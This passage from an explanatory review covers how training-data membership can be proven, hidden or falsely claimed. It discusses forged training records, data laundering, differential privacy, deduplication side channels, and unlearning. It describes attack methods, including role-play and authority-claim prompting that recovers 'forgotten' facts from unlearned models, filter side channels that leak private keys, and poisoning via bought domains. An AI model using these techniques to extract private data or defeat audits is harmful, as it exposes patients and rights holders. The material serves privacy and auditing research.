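In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed how a developer could forge this record. The developer keeps the saved weights but replaces every batch containing the letter with one that has nearly the same average gradient. The idea comes from *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), which was about developers who claim to have removed a training example's effect from a model.

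The earlier model, whose single weight is a guess at the next number, shows why this can work. Its gradient on a batch depends only on the batch's mean, so a developer who trained on 2 and 6 could claim to have trained on 3 and 5. But if the batch was 2 and 100 and every other number in the corpus is below 10, no other pair has the same mean. A real model has millions of weights or more, and a substitute batch has to match the gradient for every one, so in practice the match is only approximate.

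Kong and colleagues counted a forgery as valid if membership tests gave the same results on the real model and on the one reconstructed from the forged record. They succeeded for at least 98.8% of examples in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% in CIFAR-10, but failed on outliers. A letter about a rare reaction would probably be hard to replace. Membership tests are also most reliable on unusual examples, so the forgery works best against accusations that were already weak.

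The forged record shows only that the model could have come from other data. Kong and colleagues argue that this is enough for reasonable doubt, but civil claims have a lower standard of proof. Their forged dataset also has one fewer example than the real dataset, so an accuser who knows the real dataset's exact size can reject it.

The most direct rebuttal is to rerun the steps and measure the error:

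$$\text{error}_t=\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\text{step}(\theta_t,B'_t)\rVert$$

Here *θₜ* is the weights saved before step *t*, and *B′ₜ* is the batch the developer says it used. Even an honest record gives a small error, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured errors from honest records of at most about one in a million at standard precision. Replacing a whole batch gave errors at least 10,000 times larger, or 100 times larger with a less precise number format that speeds up training.

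Replacing one example and keeping the rest of the batch was harder to detect. The error ranged from about the size of the noise in honest training to nearly 100,000 times larger, depending on the example and the stage of training. In these experiments the model trained on every example many times, so the forger had to succeed at many steps. A language model may train on a document only once, in a large batch, so the forger would have only one step to forge. For this reason, and because the largest model tested had under six million weights, detection could be harder for language models than these results suggest.

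The expert also has to decide how much error to allow. In one case, rerunning an honest developer's record on a different processor gave errors 100 times larger than the expert would expect from their own machine, so an expert using a strict limit would have wrongly accused the developer. With the original hardware and software and the right settings, the error was zero.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, examples that closely mimic a given gradient are extremely rare. A random substitute is therefore unlikely to work, but a forger searches for good ones, and a corpus with near-copies of the letter already contains them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of training meant to resist the known forging methods.

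It would be simpler for the developer to publish a dated hash of its corpus and batch order before training, so that it can't substitute other batches after someone complains. An expert would still need to rerun some of the training steps to check that the real run used the data and order the developer committed to.

### Rewriting the evidence

A developer can also change the text before training. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles so heavily that the loss alone identified every member, with an AUC of 1.000. When they trained the model on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style, the AUC for the original articles fell to 0.539. At a 5% false positive rate, the test found 4% of members, slightly worse than guessing.

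Their countermeasure is to rewrite the suspect texts too. It tries 23 styles of writing, such as lyrics or instructions, finds those that the model continues most confidently, and refines the best one. An ordinary membership test then compares the rewritten suspect texts with rewritten texts that the developer can't have used. Li and colleagues report that this consistently restored detection. However, the procedure picks the style that best separates the two groups, and with enough styles to choose from, some separation will appear by chance even if the model never trained on the texts. An owner can guard against this by choosing the style using one half of the archive and running the final test on the other.

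Ertan and colleagues tested more ordinary fine-tuning, with three passes over the data. Their rewriting program changed each document's wording but kept its meaning, and a harsher version also removed the structure, names, numbers and dates. These are the results for Wikipedia text when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money.

| Training text | Average AUC of eight tests | AUC of the best test | Best test's true positive rate at 1% false positives |
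|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.903 | 16.4% |
| Rewritten | 0.60 | 0.752 | 7.3% |
| Rewritten, without structure or facts | 0.53 | 0.572 | 2.0% |

When the team trained all the weights, AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8 after rewriting. They argue that a judge still couldn't set a reliable threshold, because rewriting shifts the scores. They also report that the rewritten data was as useful as the original, but their evidence is thin. Fine-tuning on the original text raised the average usefulness score only from 47.8 to 49.5, so the measure could hardly detect what the model had learned.

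Developers also rewrite their data to improve it, so rewriting isn't proof of bad faith. It doesn't change any server records of the crawler's visit.

Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, is a less dependable way to hide data. In *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on protected images, then trained a student on the teacher's outputs for unrelated images. The student evaded all eleven ownership tests they tried, but both models were image classifiers.

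Results on language models suggest the opposite. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) found that attacks were about as accurate on students as on teachers overall, but that students protected members less well than teachers did. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a method where the student writes text and a teacher with access to private records corrects its predictions. Text the student wrote afterward revealed which records the teacher had used, even when the loss on the reference answers revealed little. Whether distillation hides anything probably depends on how closely the material passed between the two models resembles the protected data.

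### False accusations

Someone could look for a string that a finished model happens to predict well and claim to have planted it years ago. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) describes a similar trick with marked pictures, in which an accused developer makes a counterfeit mark to cast doubt on the real owner's. Across six marking methods, the counterfeits were statistically at least as convincing as the originals. A dated commitment stops this, because the counterfeiter can't show that the mark existed before the model did.

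A mark has to be drawn at random, as in a canary test, as well as dated. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) shows that a dishonest accuser can prepare evidence of model theft that also fits independently trained models. In the same way, someone could register the phrase "once upon a time" today and find it in every language model released next year.

The same two safeguards deal with machine-written evidence. In *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AI-generated text can get higher membership scores than real training text, even if a different model wrote it. An accuser could have a chatbot write an article, backdate it and present the score as proof. A developer could discredit an honest accuser by showing the judge many new AI-generated articles that the test also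 flags. Huang and colleagues offer a test that combines membership scores with detectors of AI-generated text, and report that it works almost as well with such text present as without it. A commitment would expose the backdated article. If the accuser had registered the article before training but never published it, only a random draw between several versions would show that the model had no preference for the supposed original.

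If a text is widely copied, someone can falsely claim to be a model's source for it without forging anything. A patients' group could reprint a drug's package leaflet on its site, extract the leaflet from a chatbot and accuse the developer of copying the site. The extraction would be genuine, but the chatbot could have learned the leaflet from any of the hundreds of pharmacies that publish it. Dating the group's page wouldn't settle the matter if the other copies were online at the same time. A random mark in the group's version would settle it, unless another site had copied that version.

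Attribution methods disagree so often that an accuser can also pick whichever one gives the answer they want. With 12 independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Randomizing a mark doesn't prevent this. To prevent it, the parties have to fix the method, the threshold and the texts before anyone sees a score, and disclose every test they run.

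Wührl and colleagues propose that creators, users and intermediary companies negotiate the criteria for each use when payments are involved, since their financial interests conflict. But publishing the method lets a dishonest supplier design data to exploit it. The developer could instead publish a hash of the agreed method and reveal the method only after the data has arrived, although that wouldn't stop the Outlier Attack, which doesn't require knowledge of the method.

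## Defenses and what they cost

A developer can remove duplicates and check data sources before training, limit what the model learns from any one record during training, and filter outputs or try to erase knowledge afterward. Of these defenses, only limiting what the model learns from each record has a mathematical guarantee, but it also reduces the model's abilities the most.

### What differential privacy guarantees

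Suppose a developer trains one model on a corpus that contains the clinic's letter and another on the same corpus without it. Differential privacy requires the two results to be hard to tell apart. For a training procedure *M*, any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit. Smaller values mean more privacy.

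Developers usually achieve this by changing four things about each training step.

1. The program computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
2. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a fixed length *C* to exactly *C*.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise in proportion to *C*.
4. It divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

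Clipping limits how much the letter can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size. A separate calculation adds up the privacy lost over all steps to give the final *ε*.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let *S* be all the models for which a test would flag the letter. The probability of landing in *S* is the true positive rate if the letter was in the data and the false positive rate if it wasn't, so, as Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, state it:

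$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{FPR}+\delta$$

Applying the definition to the models that the test would not flag gives another limit, which Jayaraman and colleagues combine with this one:

$$\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\text{FPR})$$

The table uses whichever limit is lower and ignores *δ*.

| *ε* | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | The same at 0.01% false positives |
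|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 29.8% |

At an *ε* of 8, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection against attacks with a 1% false positive rate, although it still rules out some attacks at much lower rates. An *ε* of 2 seriously limits attacks. If one letter in a thousand is in the training data, an attack that flags a letter can raise the probability that it was included from 0.1% to only about 0.7%.

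These are upper limits on an attack's success, and real attacks usually do much worse. Erlingsson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on shopping records and attacked them with a loss threshold. At an *ε* of 10, the attack found 7.8% of members at a 5% false positive rate, where the guarantee would have allowed it to find nearly all of them. A stronger attack might have found more, so the results don't show that a large *ε* is safe. The value of *ε* also depends on how it is calculated. Three ways of analyzing another of their models gave 51.2, 4.23 and 0.5.

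One reason for the gap is that differential privacy has to hold even against someone who knows every other record in the corpus. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows only that the developer used a random half of some pool. It proves that a procedure can limit this attacker to two correct guesses in three without satisfying differential privacy for any finite *ε*.

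### A language model with a guarantee

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of about one in ten billion. Google used the same 13 trillion tokens as for Gemma 2, which it trained without differential privacy. As of late 2026, no larger open model with such a guarantee seems to have appeared.

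The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one document. The clinic's letter would fit in one sequence, but the team sampled some documents up to seven times. Each copy counts separately, so the limit for *k* copies is *kε*. With two copies, *ε* is effectively 4, and the highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives rises from 7.4% to about 55%. With seven copies, the guarantee no longer usefully limits that rate.

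The team ran the 50-token memorization test on about a million training passages, allowing for small differences. It found no matches, while every ordinary Gemma model had some. A sample this size would probably have revealed a memorization rate above about three in a million.

The loss of ability is large. The table combines the team's benchmark results with a test of factual accuracy from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). In that test, each model wrote encyclopedia articles, and another model checked the claims against Wikipedia.

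| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Correct claims, articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in more than privacy, so it isn't a perfect comparison. But Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data and is about twice its size, also did much better than VaultGemma on both kinds of article. The most striking result is that VaultGemma and GPT-2 XL were about equally accurate on the science articles. Those articles all date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 XL can't have.

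Some loss of facts is unavoidable, because the training procedure can't distinguish a rare fact from a private one. If only three web pages mention a drug reaction, the clipping and noise that protect the patient's letter also make that reaction hard to learn. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with invented facts and GPT-2. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At an *ε* of 13 or less, it didn't learn even facts that appeared 60 times in each pass. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and a much larger dataset would allow more learning at the same *ε*. Ramesh and colleagues are more worried that private models make false statements in place of the facts they failed to learn. The models do this because the noise spreads probability over more words.

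Private training also takes more computing power. Averaging the noise over more examples reduces its effect, so VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences, or more than 500 million tokens per step. Google Research's model announcement, *VaultGemma*, also mentions less stable training.

### Private fine-tuning

Although a clinic can't pretrain a model privately, it can fine-tune one privately. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents tools from the VaultGemma project for companies that want to do this with their own data. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the pretraining data.

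In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that came before each one. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B completed 16.4% of those that had appeared five times and 94.7% of those that had appeared 20 times. VaultGemma completed 45.8% of those that had appeared 50 times. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers only pretraining, so it doesn't protect data added later.

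With private fine-tuning at an *ε* of 5, none of the models completed an address or number in 9,600 attempts. Ten random samples for each one also produced none. The privacy guarantee doesn't explain this for the most repeated items, because 50 copies at an *ε* of 5 give a formal limit of 250, which is too high to offer meaningful protection. The result is therefore experimental evidence, and it applies to attackers who read the model's text. As described earlier, Al Mamun and colleagues instead recovered secrets from privately trained models by comparing the loss on many candidates.

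The accuracy lost to private fine-tuning varied a great deal between models. This table shows accuracy at sorting news by topic and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, after ordinary and private fine-tuning.

| Model | News, ordinary | News, private | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
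| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma ended up guessing.

Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, but it's an unreliable defense. For Llama, it cut the completion rate at ten repetitions from 64.4% to nearly zero, but the rate at 50 repetitions was still 100%. For Gemma 3, clipping raised the rate at 50 repetitions from 61.7% to 83.3%.

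### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates makes training text harder to extract and costs the model little.

But deduplication makes whether one record is kept depend on which others are in the data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who already has a record and can add a copy of it, with a wrong label, to the training data. Suppose the developer deletes all copies of anything that appears more than once. If the original was in the data, both it and the attacker's copy are deleted. If it wasn't, the copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker can therefore find out whether the original was in the data by checking whether the model makes this mistake, which is easy to detect because it is so unusual.

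On CIFAR-10 photographs, this attack found 98% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 2.7% for LiRA. The share of members found fell to 40.9% when the developer kept one copy of each duplicate. It was 90.4% when the program removed near-duplicates and the attacker added eight.

The attack also voids the guarantee of differential privacy if the developer removes duplicates before training. The guarantee assumes that adding one record changes the data by only that record, but with deduplication, adding one record can delete several others. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because repeated text leaks much more in ordinary use. That seems right for web data, where few people will attempt such a precise attack. The choice is less clear for a dataset that strangers can contribute to and whose membership is sensitive.

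### Hiding probabilities and blocking outputs

Hiding token probabilities has no downside for ordinary users, but it deprives auditors of a useful tool. It blocks membership decoding but only slows attackers who can estimate the loss by sampling, and it can't protect a model whose weights are public.

Output filters that block exact matches with the training data miss copies with small changes, and a copy with one changed comma can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. The filters also create a new way to test whether a document is in the training data. Someone who has a clinic's letter about a patient can ask the chatbot to repeat it. If the answer breaks off, the letter is probably in the data the filter checks, and if the chatbot repeats it in full, it isn't.

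This works whether or not the model memorized the letter, because the filter checks the data itself. For the same reason, training with differential privacy wouldn't help. Debenedetti and colleagues used the filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to work out the exact date its training data ended. They also used a filter on a public language model to recover private cryptographic keys from the training data, given the text that came before them. The filter confirmed or ruled out each guess, so the model didn't need to have memorized the keys.

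A developer can make training data harder to identify by also blocking text the model never trained on, such as anything on the public web. This doesn't protect a clinic's private letters, because if the filter blocks them, the only plausible explanation is that the clinic used them for training.

### Making a model forget

If the patient asks the developer to remove her letter from a finished model, the reliable method is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for one letter. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. The simplest, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on the text it should forget. Others reward the model for giving a different answer or disrupt its internal signals when the topic comes up.

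*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested such methods. Microsoft Research publicized the test in November 2026 in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. The researchers taught Llama 3.2 3B facts about 200 invented authors and used four methods to make it forget two of them. Another language model then asked the 40 questions about those two in eight styles, such as role-play or a claim of authority, and reworded the attempts that failed. Forget quality measures how closely a model's behavior on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model that never saw the answers, with 1 as the best score.

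| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Attacks that recovered an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The standard score clearly misses something, but the last column probably overstates how much the models remembered. An automated judge rated each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. A person who checked ten answers agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. Gupta and colleagues also don't report how often the same attacks succeed on a model that never trained on the two authors, which matters because some answers are easy to guess. Their printed example is the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose surname hints at the correct answer,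 Kuwait City.

Other experiments without that weakness support the main conclusion. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other forgotten facts that nobody could deduce from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The report also describes a November 2026 study in which Anthropic tested 23 models that had supposedly forgotten how to carry out cyberattacks. Fourteen of them still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before. In some of these models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back suppressed answers.

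*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nearly 97% of "forgotten" postcodes were still recoverable from the scores that an unlearned model gave to the relevant tokens. Hiding those scores would stop this attack, but it wouldn't stop people from deducing a removed fact from others that the model retains. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that such deduction is often possible. For example, after a patient's diagnosis is removed, the model may still contain the name of the drug she takes and the fact that her clinic treats only cancer. Wang and colleagues therefore remove supporting facts too.

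A good result on the usual unlearning tests may be a warning sign. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before further fine-tuning tended to let models recover the most knowledge afterward. On one model, two methods had lowered accuracy to near chance, but it rose by about 27 percentage points after fine-tuning.

Forgetting also damages knowledge the model should keep. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses the same kind of invented authors and scores how much of that knowledge remains. The score was 0.71 after retraining without a tenth of the authors, but 0.20 after gradient ascent and 0.54 after NPO.

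Facts are much easier to delete if they were never in the model's weights. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a model that looks facts up in an external memory, so a developer can delete entries without retraining. Deleting the entries on the invented authors passed the standard test for forgetting and preserved the model's other abilities. The developer has to build the model this way from the start, and deleting an entry can't remove anything that is also stored in the weights.

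### Protecting the sources

The hashes and delayed snapshots described earlier make it harder to swap a picture or edit an encyclopedia article at the right moment, but they don't show that the original content was true. If the drug company's false page is online when a dataset's maintainer computes the hashes, the false page will pass the check. Carlini and colleagues also explain that maintainers publish lists of addresses, even though a complete copy would be safer, because copies take up a lot of storage and sharing them raises privacy and copyright problems.

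Filters catch crude poison better than plausible claims, and they can also leak information about the training data. In federated learning, a defense called FoolsGold discounts participants whose changes to the model are suspiciously alike. Debenedetti and colleagues had an attacker join the training with photographs of the same person who appeared in a target participant's photographs. If the target was taking part, the defense discounted both, and the model got no better on the attacker's pictures. This let the attacker detect the target's presence with 85% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for an attack that didn't exploit the defense.

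When poisoned data gets into training, a developer may first notice a single strange output. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces such an output back to the training examples responsible, which ordinary influence scores from EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to do. The method alters the input that produced the output in ways meant to break its connection with the poison while hardly affecting its connection with clean data, then computes the scores again. Examples whose influence drops sharply are suspected of being poisoned, and the developer can retrain without them.

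Li and colleagues tested this detection method against three attacks on three image datasets and report that it beat five others. It's promising for backdoors, where altering the input can remove the trigger. Nobody has shown that it works on a language model, where influence scores are less reliable. It would also be hard to apply to the drug company's scheme, because a chatbot that leaves hives off a list of side effects has no trigger to remove, and the developer may have no reason to investigate.

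### The conflict over disclosure

Rights holders need to know what data a model was trained on to check claims about it, but disclosing the sources developers use also makes it easier for attackers to poison them. As a compromise, laws in the European Union and California require general descriptions of the data.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, they must name large public datasets, describe licensed and synthetic data, and say which crawlers they used and when. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers don't have to list individual pages or works.

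California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires less detail about websites and no list of domains. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information. The patient couldn't learn from either law's disclosures whether a developer used her letter, and a small clinic's website would probably not appear on the EU list.

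Rights holders can argue that this leaves out the people who most need the information. A large newspaper can guess that developers scraped it, but a novelist with a small website can't, and even the newspaper won't learn which articles a developer used. Developers reply that detailed lists would reveal their choice of data to competitors and show attackers where to plant malicious data. The security concern is real, since Carlini and colleagues' attacker needed only the published addresses and the money to buy lapsed domains.

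That argument is strong against publishing a list of exact addresses without hashes, because other people will use the list to download the data again. It's much weaker against a list of large domains that a developer publishes after training. Attackers can't change a finished model's training data, and they hardly need an official document to guess that the next model will use Wikipedia, just as the Pravda network didn't need one to publish its millions of articles.

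A developer could disclose more at less risk by letting website owners check whether their own pages are in the corpus. Owners would have to prove that they control the site, so a stranger couldn't look up a clinic's letters. But attackers own websites too, and they could use the service to learn which of their planted pages had passed the filters.
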